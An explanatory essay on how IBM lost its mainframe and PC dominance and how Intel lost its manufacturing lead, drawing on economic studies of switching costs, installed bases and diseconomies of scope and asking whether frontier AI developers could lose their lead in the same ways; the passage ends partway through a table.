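# Why IBM and Intel lost their dominance in computing, and whether leading AI developers could lose theirs

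## What does it mean for a computing firm to be dominant, and to be displaced?

IBM and Intel are American companies that in turn held the strongest position in the computer industry. IBM (International Business Machines) dominated business computing from the 1960s to about 1990. Its main product was the mainframe, a large central computer that organizations such as banks, airlines and government departments used for their accounts and records. Intel dominated microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, from the 1990s to the late 2010s, and for most of that time it also ran the most advanced chip factories in the world. Each company had more money, customers and engineers than its challengers, but still lost the positions that had looked safest.

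Economists call the established leader of a market the incumbent, and a firm new to that market an entrant. Displacement is the incumbent's loss of its dominant position, even if the company survives or later recovers. Dominance is harder to define because people often use the word for two different things. In *How to lose a monopoly*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans distinguished a firm's power in the market for its own product from its use of that power to control the wider industry. This distinction hardly mattered in the 1970s, when a company that dominated mainframes dominated computing as a whole, but it is very important for explaining what happened next.

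### The two firms at their height

The figures below compare IBM in 1985 with Intel in 2011 and are not adjusted for inflation. The IBM column comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Or, in Other Words* (1986). The Intel column comes from the company's annual results, its 2011 *Form 10-K* (the yearly report that American companies file with the securities regulator), and market shares by number of chips from IDC's *Worldwide PC Microprocessor Revenues in 2011 Rise 13.2% Compared to 2010*.

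| | IBM, 1985 | Intel, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50.1 billion | $54 billion |
| Net income | $6.6 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Research and development | $4.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Employees | 405,536 | 100,100 |
| Share of main market | 62.6% of computers costing over $350,000 | 80.1% of PC processors of all kinds; 94.5% of those for servers and workstations |
| Nearest rival's share | Burroughs, 6.5% | AMD, 19.7% and 5.5% |

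In 1985 IBM made far more profit than General Motors, which had nearly twice the sales. IBM's stock market value was $95.7 billion, more than that of all listed Swiss companies together. The market research firm IDC (1985) put IBM's share of the mainframe market at 67.4% of machines sold and 76.1% of revenue. IBM was also the largest seller of cheaper computers, but it had only 20.0% of the market for machines priced between $12,000 and $350,000, and 27.7% of the market for those below $12,000.

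In 1986, few observers expected trouble for IBM. Marcom (1986), in *Tomorrow*, an article in The Wall Street Journal, described a company that seemed "invincible" and reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that its revenue would reach $202 billion by 1995. By many estimates, IBM had only to keep its share of a growing industry to reach that figure. Marcom listed five obstacles, including IBM's size, falling prices and Japanese competition, but not the movement of work from mainframes to smaller machines. Nineteen months later, Carroll and Gilman (1987) reported on that movement at length in the same newspaper, in *Big Blues*. IBM's 1995 revenue was about $72 billion, a little over a third of the forecast, based on IBM (2004), which gave revenue for 1996 as $75.94 billion, up 6% on the year before.

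Intel's margin over its nearest competitor was wider still. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which makes processors that run the same programs as Intel's, reported revenue of $6.57 billion for 2011 (AMD, 2012), less than Intel spent on research alone. Intel also believed that it was years ahead in manufacturing. Each generation of chip technology, or process node, is named after a nominal size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2011 Intel began making chips at 22 nm with a new three-dimensional transistor, and it told the trade journalist Montgomery that other chipmakers were at least three years behind with that design. A year later, Intel's executives told investors that it was about four years ahead of the nearest foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs (Barak, 2012, *Intel vindicated by TSMC/ARM announcement*). These were Intel's own estimates,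 though outside analysts agreed that it was at least a year ahead at 22 nm, and probably a whole generation ahead with the new transistor. The road map in Intel's *revolutionary 22nm transistor technology presentation* set out a new generation every two years, with 10 nm in production by 2015. By the start of 2021, S&P Global (2021) reported that repeated manufacturing problems had eroded Intel's lead.

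### What protects a leader

Positions like these look safe because several advantages grow with size or with time, and an entrant starts without them.

Economies of scale are the most familiar. Cost per unit falls as output grows, mainly because fixed costs are spread over more units. An operating system that costs $100 million to write costs $100 a copy if a million people buy it, and $1 a copy if a hundred million do. According to the two processor makers' 2011 accounts, Intel spent almost six times as much on research and development as AMD, yet this was a smaller share of its revenue (about 16%, against 22% for AMD). Intel's budget also paid for new manufacturing technology, while AMD depended on an outside foundry for its chips. Fixed costs also raise the cost per unit when sales fall short. Intel noted in its Form 10-K that each new generation brought significant start-up costs in every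 factory, and a company needs high sales to recover such costs.

The learning curve depends on past output rather than present size. As a manufacturer's total production accumulates, its unit cost falls and its yield (the proportion of chips on a silicon wafer that work) rises. Suppose that half of the laptop processors on each wafer work when a factory starts on a new design, and nine in ten work two years later. If the wafer costs the same, each working chip now costs 44% less. A rival that builds an equally large factory at that point would still start with about half its chips working. An analyst whom Montgomery interviewed said that an early start on the three-dimensional transistor would likewise let Intel get the bugs out before the industry's next big change of equipment.

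A platform is a set of compatible products and standards on which other firms and users build. Its installed base is the stock of machines, programs and data that customers already have on it. An office with fifty Windows computers and accounting software that runs only on Windows will replace a broken computer with another Windows computer almost without thinking. IBM had this advantage on a very large scale. Loomis (1993) wrote in *Dinosaurs?*, a Fortune article, that big customers had so much IBM equipment that they were "virtually forced" to choose compatible IBM machines when they next bought.

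Switching costs kept customers from leaving. These are whatever a customer must spend, relearn or rewrite to move to another supplier. Someone who changes from an iPhone to an Android phone faces small ones, such as buying apps again and moving photos and messages. For a company with twenty years of its own payroll and billing programs, they could exceed the price of the new computer. *The IBM Problem*, a trade-press forum from the mainframe era, described how customers kept running old programs on new machines that imitated the old ones, because converting the programs would have cost more. The supplier with the best imitation therefore won the sale. One contributor expected stored data to bind customers in the same way in the next round: "he who has the data gets the customer."

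Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A person buys Microsoft Office partly because colleagues send Office files. Network effects can also be indirect. Software companies write first for the most common platform, the supply of programs attracts more users, and those users attract more software companies. Unlike switching costs, network effects influence people who have never bought anything from the incumbent, because newcomers to computing also want the system that most other people use.

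These advantages come with a product or platform, and the incumbent keeps them only as long as it controls that platform. Amdahl, a company led by the former chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframes, sold machines that ran IBM customers' existing programs, so customers could switch suppliers and keep their programs. *How Big was IBM?*, from the newsletter The Chip Letter, put IBM's mainframe share at 70% to 80% in the 1960s and 60% to 70% at the start of the 1980s, after compatible machines had spread. The advantages also help little when customers find a different kind of machine for the same work.

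### Four kinds of loss

People use the word "losing" of at least four different events, and a company can suffer one of them without the others.

The simplest form of displacement is a loss of market share, when more customers choose a rival's product of the same kind. Share depends on what is counted and how the market is defined. IDC put IBM's share of mainframes at 67.4% by number and 76.1% by value, and the figures differ because IBM sold more of the expensive machines. A leader can therefore lose many sales of cheaper machines and keep most of the revenue.

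A firm can also lose control of a standard while its products continue to sell. IBM launched its Personal Computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Other manufacturers bought the same parts and built machines that ran the same programs. IBM's design became the standard for personal computers, but IBM no longer controlled how it developed. In 1985 IBM still had three times Apple's share of small computers, so the loss of control was hard to see in sales figures. It became clearer later in profits and market value. Loomis reported that Microsoft earned $700 million and Intel $1.1 billion in 1992, and that the stock market valued the two together at $48 billion, compared with $30 billion for IBM.

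A company can also keep its market while the market becomes less important, which is harder to see from inside the company. Carroll and Gilman reported in 1987 that mainframes still brought in some 60% of IBM's profit while becoming "a less crucial part of the computer landscape." Evans observed that IBM still dominates mainframes, and that the total processing capacity of those in use has grown more than tenfold since 2000. Microsoft went through something similar. There were perhaps 100 million personal computers in the world in 1995 and 1.5 billion when Evans wrote, most of them running Windows, yet over those years software companies turned first to the web and then to smartphones. Evans compared such a business to a castle whose moat still works after the trade routes have moved. Market share doesn't measure this kind of loss, because it may stay as high as ever while new companies,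 investors and developers move elsewhere.

Financial crisis is different again, because it concerns the company's accounts and may come well after the loss of position or without one. IBM lost about $5 billion in 1992, after $11.6 billion in charges for staff departures and plant closings, so much of the reported loss came from shrinking a company built for greater sales. Associated Press' *IBM Seeks to Revive Its Line of Large Computers* reported that IBM's profit fell 0.4% in 1985, seven years before the $5 billion loss. It was the company's first annual decline since 1979, and the article attributed it partly to slow mainframe sales in the United States.

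IBM lost some of its share in mainframes and lost control of the personal computer. It kept a mainframe business, but that business mattered less and less to the rest of computing, and the company came close to financial collapse in the early 1990s. Intel lost its manufacturing lead and much of its processor market to rivals. It remained strong in central processors, but spending in data centres moved towards Nvidia's graphics chips, and Intel made heavy losses in the 2020s.

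Both firms survived. IBM reported its fifth straight year of record revenue in 1999, at $87.5 billion, and The Chip Letter put its market value in 2025 at around $230 billion. Intel's recovery is more recent and less settled. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $16.51 billion, with data-centre sales up 78%, the strongest growth in that business for 15 years. The next day Intel's shares fell by as much as 30.3%, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026), which reported a loss of $11.4 billion over the first nine months of the year. Loomis noted in 1993 that whether IBM would "make it" depended on what the phrase meant. She thought IBM was almost certain to survive in some form but would find it hard to return to the ranks of superior companies. Similarly, a claim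 that a firm has lost or regained its dominance is empty unless it specifies the market or the standard in question.

The same question now arises for the developers of frontier models, the AI models at or near the best general capability available at the time. A few firms lead, with very large amounts of compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs the models) and large revenues to pay for more. People planning AI governance often assume that these firms will keep leading, for example when they rely on commitments from a short list of developers. For such plans, it matters whether a developer loses its financial strength or its technical lead. A developer in financial trouble would still be the right one to regulate if it had the best models. It would no longer be the right one if the most capable models came from somewhere else, even if it kept its customers and revenue, and its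 sales figures might not show the change for years.

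## Why did IBM dominate mainframes for decades, and why did that business collapse around 1991?

IBM's dominance rested on System/360, a family of computers that it announced in 1964. Before then, one maker's computers often could not run each other's programs. A company that outgrew its small IBM 1400 had to rewrite or adapt its software even if it bought another IBM machine. System/360 had six models of different sizes that ran the same software, so a customer could start with a small one and move up without rewriting its programs. IBM took a very large risk on the project, which Loomis reported cost about $20 billion in 1993 money and needed five new factories. IBM's workforce grew from 87,000 to 198,000 between 1963 and 1966.

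Compatibility helped customers, but it also tied them to IBM. Airlines wrote reservation systems for these machines and banks wrote programs to process accounts, and as the programs accumulated, the computer became a small part of the total cost. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) put hardware at between a fifth and a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget. On those figures, a rival selling its machine at half IBM's price would have saved the customer at most an eighth of the budget, before the cost of rewriting its programs.

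System/370, the successor IBM introduced in 1970, ran the older family's programs, so these ties carried over. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) noted that economists disagreed about this policy of compatibility. Some thought IBM was keeping rivals out, and others thought it was protecting its customers' existing investments. The two effects are hard to separate because the same compatibility produced both.

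IBM was also good at selling. It had supplied businesses with punched-card machines long before it made computers, so its salespeople already knew the accounting departments that would use them. It overtook Sperry Rand, whose Univac computers had come earlier. IBM could let another firm open a market, then enter with an improved product and better support. In a 1996 study, Bresnahan and Greenstein used the word "co-invention" for the work users do to fit a new technology to their own business, such as redesigning how a bank clears cheques. They argued that IBM built its position by helping customers with this work while it developed the machines.

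### Why direct entry failed

Direct entry means competing with the incumbent in its own market by selling the same kind of product. General Electric and RCA both had the money and engineers to try it, and RCA made its Spectra computers compatible with System/360. Both left the industry at the start of the 1970s, when General Electric sold its computer business to Honeywell and RCA sold its own to Sperry.

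Burroughs, Univac, NCR and Honeywell developed general-purpose platforms that were incompatible with IBM's. They lasted longer, but succeeded mostly in niches. NCR did well with small systems for shops and some banks. Honeywell and Univac sold to the federal government, especially the armed forces, and Honeywell also sold computers that managed the air conditioning in large buildings. Control Data specialized in machines for heavy scientific calculation. These customers generally depended less on business software written for IBM machines, so they gave up less by choosing another supplier.

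IBM's customers in the main business market rarely left. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, cited 1970s surveys in which about 90% of IBM's customers stayed with the company when they bought again, compared with 60% to 80% for other makers.

By the early 1990s IBM's old mainframe rivals were in poor shape. Control Data had failed to revive its business, AT&T had bought NCR, and Honeywell's computer business belonged to the French company Bull. Burroughs and Sperry had merged to form Unisys, which did well to avoid losses. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1994), in *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing*, therefore doubted that competition from other mainframe makers explained IBM's troubles. Makers of compatible machines, such as Amdahl, had taken some of IBM's sales, but they depended on the same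 customers, so they would suffer from the same fall in demand.

### What an installed base was worth

Greenstein tested how much IBM gained from having equipment already in place, using records of the mainframes that US federal agencies bought between 1972 and 1983. IBM was much weaker in government than in private industry. By Greenstein's count, its share of the general-purpose systems in federal offices fell from about 40% in 1971 to 28% in 1983. Many people blamed politics. Officials widely believed that the committee overseeing government purchasing, chaired by Congressman Jack Brooks, delayed orders for IBM machines.

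The study covered more than 550 purchases by offices that had previously used one supplier or none. For each purchase, a statistical model gave every supplier a score and converted the scores into probabilities:

P(supplier *j* wins) = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*u*ₖ)

Here *u* is a supplier's score, and the sum runs over all five of the main suppliers. The score depended on the office's needs, whether the supplier already had a system there, and that system's size and age. Greenstein then added separate terms for IBM to test whether its installed base had less effect on its score than other firms' installed bases had on theirs.

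Already having a system installed at the customer mattered a great deal. For suppliers other than IBM, it added more than 2 to the score, multiplying the odds of winning against any given rival by more than seven. The size of the installation mattered much less. This fits a one-time switching cost, such as retraining staff and learning a new operating system, that doesn't depend on how many machines the customer owns.

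IBM's advantage with existing customers came from its compatible System/360 and 370 family, and the company's name and past service added little. Greenstein found that offices with a 360 or 370 chose IBM again about as often as other firms' customers stayed with their suppliers. In offices that had only older IBM machines, such as a 1400, IBM did about as well as if it had never supplied a system there. Grouping the two kinds of office together had made IBM seem to gain less from its installed base than its rivals did.

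This evidence is indirect, because the model does not separate customers who stayed to avoid switching costs from those who stayed because the product was good. Greenstein also thought IBM may have lost some sales because of political pressure. But general hostility to IBM would not explain why it kept the offices that could buy a compatible replacement and lost many of those that could not.

### Growth outside IBM's market

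If an installed base protects its owner so well, a challenger has a better chance among customers who do not have one. Bresnahan and Greenstein use this idea to explain how IBM eventually lost its position. They argue that the important competition in computing is between platforms, which include users' skills and software as well as suppliers' products. A new platform can rarely displace an established one among the same customers, but it can grow in a separate market and move into the incumbent's market when it is ready. This is known as indirect entry.

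Minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, first sold to engineers and scientists who wrote their own programs and had little use for IBM's expensive support. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading maker, introduced its VAX computers in 1977 and first sold them to technically skilled users. The hardware was similar to that of DEC's earlier machines, but DEC later added business software, simple maintenance contracts and a wider range of sizes. These additions and programs from independent software companies made the VAX suitable for ordinary offices. DEC had already grown large by the time it competed with IBM for many of the same customers.

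Workstations, powerful desktop computers for individual engineers, developed in a similar way. Personal computers (PCs) started even further from IBM's main business. The basic design of the Apple II took only months, as did VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, so a new firm could enter the market with little money. PCs replaced some uses of larger computers, such as shared access to a mainframe, but those uses had never been important to IBM. Large companies bought PCs for their staff and kept their accounts on the mainframe.

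IBM also made smaller machines. It launched the PC that became the industry standard, and its System/3, 4300 and 9370 ranges of mid-sized computers all earned a lot of money. But none of these ranges became a lasting platform like System/360. Bresnahan and Greenstein suggested this may have been because IBM's managers did not foresee the new market, preferred to enter it as a "strong second", or worried that new machines would take sales from existing ones.

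Loomis's account of the RISC processor supports the last of these. IBM invented this simpler, faster kind of chip in 1974, and it suited mid-sized computers particularly well. By then IBM had merged its separate sales force for smaller machines into a single division, so nobody had a strong interest in promoting the chip. Managers also knew that cheaper machines might take business from mainframes. They delayed, and other companies sold RISC computers first.

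For years the smaller machines spread without replacing mainframes. Mainframes' share of US spending on larger computers fell sharply from 1970 to the mid-1980s, but large organizations, which were IBM's best customers, continued to rely on them in their central computer departments throughout the 1980s.

### The client/server crash

Networks connected the two markets. A mainframe did nearly all the work itself, and people used it through simple terminals. In a client/server system, programs run partly on each user's PC (the client), which provides an easy-to-use interface, and partly on a more powerful shared computer (the server), which manages the shared data. For instance, a clerk adding a new employee fills in a form on a PC, which checks the entries and sends them to a server that updates the personnel records.

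A PC or a workstation alone could not have replaced a mainframe, but together they offered a cheaper and more pleasant way to do the same work, using parts from many competing suppliers. They could also draw on chips, software and programmers that already existed because the smaller machines had grown up in separate markets. By the late 1980s, suppliers were demonstrating prototypes and the trade press was predicting a rapid change.

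Mainframe sales suffered before most customers had switched, because many kept their machines but stopped buying more. In a 1994 study, Bresnahan and Greenstein compared more than 10,000 computer sites in 1984-86 with a similar number in 1989-91. Each sample covered over half of all US mainframe users. They counted a site as expanding if its mainframe capacity rose and stayed higher for at least two years. The proportion of sites that expanded fell from 33% to 25%, so about a quarter of the expected demand had disappeared. The proportion that reduced their capacity hardly changed.

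The recession of 1990-91 cannot fully explain this, because computing budgets grew in 1990 and rose slightly in 1991. After allowing for the recession, the study estimated that over 1,400 mainframe projects were "missing" across the country. Client/server systems had not taken over this work either, since large organizations moved few important programs to them before 1993. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred from the missing purchases that buyers were waiting, and managers told interviewers and trade journalists the same thing.

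A supplier can lose a lot of revenue when customers postpone purchases, even if none of them leave. Suppose 100 companies each replace their mainframe every five years, so the manufacturer sells 20 a year. If every company postpones its next purchase by two years to see how a new technology develops, the manufacturer sells nothing for two years, though all 100 companies still use its machines.

### Why so many buyers waited

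The 1994 and 1996 studies also tested popular explanations of who would leave mainframes and who would stay. The 1996 study took 12,545 establishments that had used mainframes in 1989 and followed them until the end of 1994. In that time, about 60% acquired server-type hardware, broadly defined, but only 15% removed their last mainframe.

| Explanation | What it implies | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|
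| Cheaper computing | Mainframe makers can no longer charge a premium | Demand fell, but the remaining customers still paid a premium |
| Easier computing | Complex organizations, the most frustrated with mainframes, switch first | They switched last |
| Lock-in by the supplier | Customers with much of the manufacturer's own software stay longest | They were slower to start, but not clearly slower to finish |
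| Resistance by computer departments | Sites with much in-house software stay longest | Complex sites of this kind started late but did not finish late |
| Size | Small establishments switch first | There was no clear pattern by size |
| Cost of co-invention | Sites with simple, self-contained work switch first | Scientific and engineering sites switched first |

The clearest contrast was between scientific sites and those that ran large databases. A laboratory can move its calculations to another machine with little effect on anyone beyond the few skilled people involved, but a bank's account system connects branches, clerks, cash machines and customers, and an error can stop the business. In the 1994 study, a site where scientific programs made up half of the software reduced its mainframe purchases by about 6 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) relative to other sites, when the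 average expansion was a little over 8 MIPS. Sites with large databases on their most powerful mainframes reduced their purchases least.

The 1996 study found that establishments began to switch in the same order. Oil, chemical and electrical companies were among the first, while banks, insurers and local governments came late. The organizations with the most to gain from easier computing also had the most work to redesign. They needed new job descriptions, procedures and programs that fit together, which the computer department could not simply buy. Many companies also ran their old and new systems side by side for months, because a failure would have been very expensive.

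These results reject only the strongest form of the lock-in theory. Switching costs were real, since close ties to a mainframe maker did delay the start of a switch. But the ties did not hold customers permanently, partly because mainframe makers rewrote their own important programs to run on the new servers. Customers who depended on small software companies were slower to finish switching, because these companies often could not afford to convert their products for a few users. The evidence on finishing is weaker than the evidence on starting, because so few establishments had finished by 1994. Bresnahan and Greenstein also acknowledged in 1994 that complex sites might have been waiting for better software or common standards, which would produce a similar pattern.

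The studies help explain both the crash and what was left afterwards. IBM lost its less committed customers first, and it could still charge high prices to those who stayed. Because customers switched slowly, IBM also had what Bresnahan and Greenstein called "breathing space", several years to find a new strategy.

### Losses and recovery

IBM's reported results, rounded, show how quickly its position changed.

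| | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $69.0 billion | $64.8 billion | $64.5 billion | $62.7 billion |
| Net profit or loss | $6.0 billion profit | $2.8 billion loss | $5.0 billion loss | $8.1 billion loss |
| Employees at year end | 374,000 | 344,000 | 302,000 | 256,000 |

Revenue fell by only 9% over three years, but with fixed costs as large as IBM's, even a small fall can cause a loss. Most of the 1991 loss came from a change in accounting for retired employees' health care, while the 1992 and 1993 losses included large charges for cutting jobs and closing plants. IBM incurred these charges because it had let its costs build up. Its workforce had peaked at 407,000 in 1986, and Loomis, writing in 1993, reported that its managers had until recently defended a long-standing practice of avoiding layoffs.

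John Akers, the chief executive, had begun to divide IBM into more independent businesses, and many people expected a full break-up. Akers announced his resignation in January 1993. The board replaced him with Louis Gerstner, who came from the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco and had never run a computer company. Loomis expected Gerstner to continue Akers's work, perhaps by splitting IBM into more than seven pieces, but Gerstner kept the company together. He thought large customers wanted one supplier that could make equipment from many manufacturers work together, and that IBM was one of the few firms broad enough to do it.

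Studies of buyers suggest why IBM found a market for services. Client/server computing gave customers a choice of suppliers but left them to combine the products and reorganize their work. Bresnahan and Greenstein argued in 1994 that firms could make money by helping customers do this, and that the old mainframe makers should seek profits in services and software. IBM returned to profit that year. By 2001, services brought in about $35 billion of its $86 billion revenue, and its staff also installed and ran competitors' equipment. IBM had replaced much of its lost business but had not regained control over the direction of computing.

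In 2021 IBM separated the business that ran customers' computer systems into a new company, Kyndryl. In 2024 it earned about $27 billion from software, $21 billion from consulting and $14 billion from infrastructure, the division that includes mainframes. Mainframe sales are therefore a small part of IBM's revenue, but the machines also bring in revenue from the operating systems, databases, storage and support that their owners buy from IBM. Mainframe sales rise and fall with each new model. After IBM released the z17 in 2025, its mainframe revenue in the third quarter was about 60% higher than a year earlier.

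Much of this business depends on old programs that customers are reluctant to replace. Many are in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 that fewer and fewer programmers know. In February 2026 IBM's shares fell about 13% in one day, their largest one-day fall since 2000, after the AI developer Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could speed up modernizing COBOL systems. Investors feared that AI would make the programs cheap to rewrite, removing customers' main reason to stay with IBM.

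The fear is reasonable, but rewriting code is only part of the cost of leaving. Bresnahan and Greenstein estimated in the 1990s that programming by a customer's own staff and consultants made up no more than about a third of the cost of a large computing project, while customers behaved as if about four-fifths of the cost was unrecoverable. They attributed much of the difference to the disruption of changing how an organization works. A bank that uses AI to translate its account system still has to test it, move its data, retrain its staff and accept the risk of failure. AI may make these tasks cheaper too, but it can also help programmers maintain the old code, making it easier for a bank to keep its mainframe.

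## Why did IBM lose control of the personal computer it launched?

While its mainframes still dominated business computing, IBM launched the personal computer (PC) that became the industry's standard design. The machine outsold Apple's within two years, but by the end of the decade other PC makers had stopped following IBM's lead.

### How IBM built a PC in a year

The first small computers sold mainly to hobbyists, so IBM had little reason to care about them. This changed in the late 1970s, when office workers began buying Apple II computers to run the VisiCalc spreadsheet and other machines to run WordStar, a word processor. Many of them worked for companies that bought IBM's mainframes, but IBM had nothing suitable to sell them. Its 5100 desktop computer started at $9,000, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026). An IBM office in Boca Raton, Florida, began work on a cheaper machine in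 1978, but it was still unfinished two years later because senior managers kept changing it to fit IBM's other products.

In July 1980 Bill Lowe, who led the Boca Raton group, told IBM's top management committee that the company's culture would not allow it to build a PC. He suggested buying one from a company such as Apple or Atari. Frank Cary, the chief executive, wanted IBM to make its own. He gave Lowe a month to produce a plan and about a year to deliver the machine. Lowe soon left for a promotion, and Don Estridge, a manager who had an Apple II at home, took over the project.

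Cary made the group an independent business unit that reported directly to him. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how he protected it from other divisions. Senior managers at IBM could normally object to another division's plans and take the dispute to the management committee. Cary let them object to the PC group's plans, but only if they travelled immediately to headquarters in Armonk, New York, to defend the objection. Nobody objected during the following year. John Opel, who succeeded Cary as chief executive in January 1981, also supported the group.

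Estridge's group bought most of the computer's parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, the 8088, Tandon the disk drives, Zenith the power supplies and Epson the printers. IBM's own factories could also bid, and its plant in Lexington, Kentucky, won the keyboard contract, according to *Disintermediation*, a history of the PC industry (Langlois, 2021). The group published the machine's technical details so that other firms could write programs and make add-on parts for it. It also sold the PC through Sears and the ComputerLand chain of shops instead of depending on IBM's own salespeople.

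IBM could move this fast because separate companies already sold most of the parts. Apple and other PC makers had encouraged outside suppliers and could not stop them from working with IBM too (Bresnahan 2004, *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry*). Software companies could also adapt their programs easily, because the new machine worked much like computers that used CP/M, the most popular operating system for business PCs.

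IBM wanted to use the CP/M operating system but could not agree terms with its owner, Digital Research, whose founder feared that IBM would learn the company's secrets. IBM turned to Microsoft, a firm of about 32 people that was already supplying programming languages for the PC. Microsoft found a close imitation of CP/M at another small company, Seattle Computer Products, and bought all the rights to it for $50,000 in July 1981. IBM paid Microsoft a flat fee and accepted a non-exclusive licence, so Microsoft could sell the same system to other manufacturers as MS-DOS. Digital Research's version of CP/M for the PC arrived eight months after the launch and cost $240, several times as much as IBM charged for Microsoft's system.

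IBM announced the PC on 12 August 1981. Estridge's group expected to sell a million in three years, although the official forecast was about 200,000. The group's estimate proved right. In 1983 IBM sold 670,000 PCs, compared with Apple's 640,000, and in 1984 the PC business had revenue of more than $4 billion. As a separate company it would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world.

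### The end of the unit's independence

The unit began to lose its special status while sales were still growing. In 1983 IBM renamed it the Entry Systems Division and ended its direct line to the chief executive, Opel. Two levels of management now separated Estridge from Opel, and Estridge began spending several days a week at headquarters dealing with internal disputes.

Some of the unit's products also failed. Late in 1983 IBM announced the PCjr, a cheaper machine for the home. It had an awkward keyboard with small keys, was expensive for a home computer, and could not run all the software that ran on the ordinary PC. IBM had to write off unsold stock. Bresnahan and colleagues noted that a small PC company would have counted the same sales as a success, but newspapers covered the PCjr as an IBM failure. Then the only supplier of hard disks for the PC/AT, a more powerful model launched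 in 1984, delivered faulty disks. Other managers pointed out that IBM's normal rules required a second supplier for important parts.

The quarrels over sales commissions had more to do with the PC's success. IBM's salespeople had always controlled the company's dealings with its large customers. Now a customer's staff could buy an IBM computer at Sears, and that customer's salesperson might earn nothing from the sale. IBM wrote complicated rules about who could sell to whom and who received the commission. Authorized dealers added to the confusion by reselling machines to unauthorized ones.

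In January 1985 IBM gave its National Distribution Division control of PC sales to shops, which officially ended the PC unit's independence. IBM soon moved Estridge to manufacturing, and he died in an air crash that August. Lowe returned to run the division, and in June IBM moved 200 of the division's senior staff from Florida to an office near Armonk. From then on the division had to consult the rest of IBM before releasing a product. Its new machines were reliable but expensive, and they usually came out later than competitors' machines. Sales figures showed little sign of these problems in 1985 and 1986, because the PC/AT, which the unit had designed while it was still fairly independent, continued to sell well.

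### Clones, the PS/2 and Windows

By March 1983 other companies were selling more than 20 clones, computers that could run most or all of the IBM PC's software. Their makers could buy the same processor from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft. The main obstacle was the BIOS, a small built-in program that connected the operating system to the hardware. IBM held the copyright on its BIOS and successfully took legal action against the first companies that copied it. Compaq, a new company, worked out what the program did and wrote its own version without infringing the copyright. Others followed, and other manufacturers made more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold in 1986.

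IBM was also losing control of the PC's technical standards, and Bresnahan gave two examples. Customers found IBM's display standard inadequate, and a small company called Hercules sold a card that produced sharper graphics. Lotus made its leading spreadsheet, 1-2-3, work with the card, and the Hercules design became a standard that IBM did not control. When programs outgrew the PC's memory, Lotus, Intel and Microsoft published their own standard for adding more. These companies sold products to users of every compatible PC, so they gained from improvements to the PC whether or not IBM made them.

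In 1986 Compaq became the first company to sell a PC with Intel's new 80386 processor. Buyers had worried that a clone might be an inferior copy, but now a clone maker had a more advanced PC than IBM.

IBM tried to regain control with a new range, the PS/2. Bresnahan and colleagues date it to 1988, but IBM announced it in April 1987 (Langlois's 1995 *Cognition and Capabilities* also gives 1987). The earlier date does not weaken their argument, because the PC division had lost its independence more than two years before. The larger PS/2 models used a new bus, the set of connections through which add-on cards communicate with the rest of the computer. IBM owned the design, called MicroChannel, and cards from older PCs did not fit it. A company with spare network cards could reuse them in a Compaq but would have to buy new ones for these models.

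MicroChannel mattered to IBM's mainframe managers because, with related software changes, it would help PCs use data stored on large systems. Few PC buyers needed this yet. IBM also withdrew its best-selling PC, the PC/AT, from the US market. In 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and several other companies announced their own improved bus, EISA, which accepted both old and new cards. IBM soon sold a PS/2 without MicroChannel and eventually gave up the design. EISA did not last long either, and a later design from Intel became more important.

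IBM also lost control of the operating system. IBM and Microsoft had agreed to develop a successor to MS-DOS, called OS/2, but IBM's managers spent years undecided between depending on Microsoft and writing their own system. Bresnahan and colleagues argued that the PC division no longer had a manager independent enough to make a deal with Microsoft quickly. Other parts of IBM joined an alliance with DEC to promote Unix, a rival operating system, which made Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, more suspicious of IBM. Meanwhile, Microsoft kept working on Windows, which added menus and pictures to MS-DOS. The first two versions had little success, but Windows 3.0, released in 1990, sold very well. The partnership broke up, and OS/2 became a competitor to Windows, which won easily.

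The clones helped Microsoft at IBM's expense. Under the original deal, Microsoft received no extra fee for the operating system when IBM sold another PC, but each clone maker had to buy its own licence. By 1991 Microsoft was earning $140 million in a single quarter, and that year Novell, another software company, offered $80 million for all of Digital Research.

Microsoft eventually gained the kind of control that IBM had wanted from MicroChannel. Throughout the 1980s, Microsoft sold to any manufacturer and kept its products compatible with older ones, and it began to act like the owner of a proprietary standard only after Windows had become one. IBM acted like the owner of the PC standard when customers could already buy equivalent machines from other companies.

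### One reputation, two kinds of customer

Bresnahan and colleagues explain IBM's reversal through diseconomies of scope, the extra costs of running an old and a new business in one firm. Economists usually expect the opposite. If C is the cost of supplying a market, and A and B are the old and new markets, economies of scope exist when

C(A and B together) < C(A alone) + C(B alone)

Coca-Cola, for example, can sell several drinks under one famous name, which is cheaper than building a new name for each. With diseconomies of scope, by contrast, one firm running two businesses does worse than two separate firms would.

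A firm can often avoid this by duplicating the asset that causes the trouble. General Electric, for example, used almost entirely different assets for its locomotive and financial businesses. But some assets belong to the whole firm however it organizes its divisions, and Bresnahan and colleagues call these "necessarily shared." A credit rating is one example. In the 2008 financial crisis, losses in one small unit of the insurer AIG cut off credit to all its other divisions. IBM's necessarily shared asset was its reputation.

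Their model has four stages.

| Stage | What happens in the model | What happened at IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An outside firm opens a new market | Small companies created the PC, and VisiCalc and WordStar brought it into offices |
| Institute investment | The incumbent enters with assets that it built for the old market | The Boca Raton group sold a PC under IBM's name |
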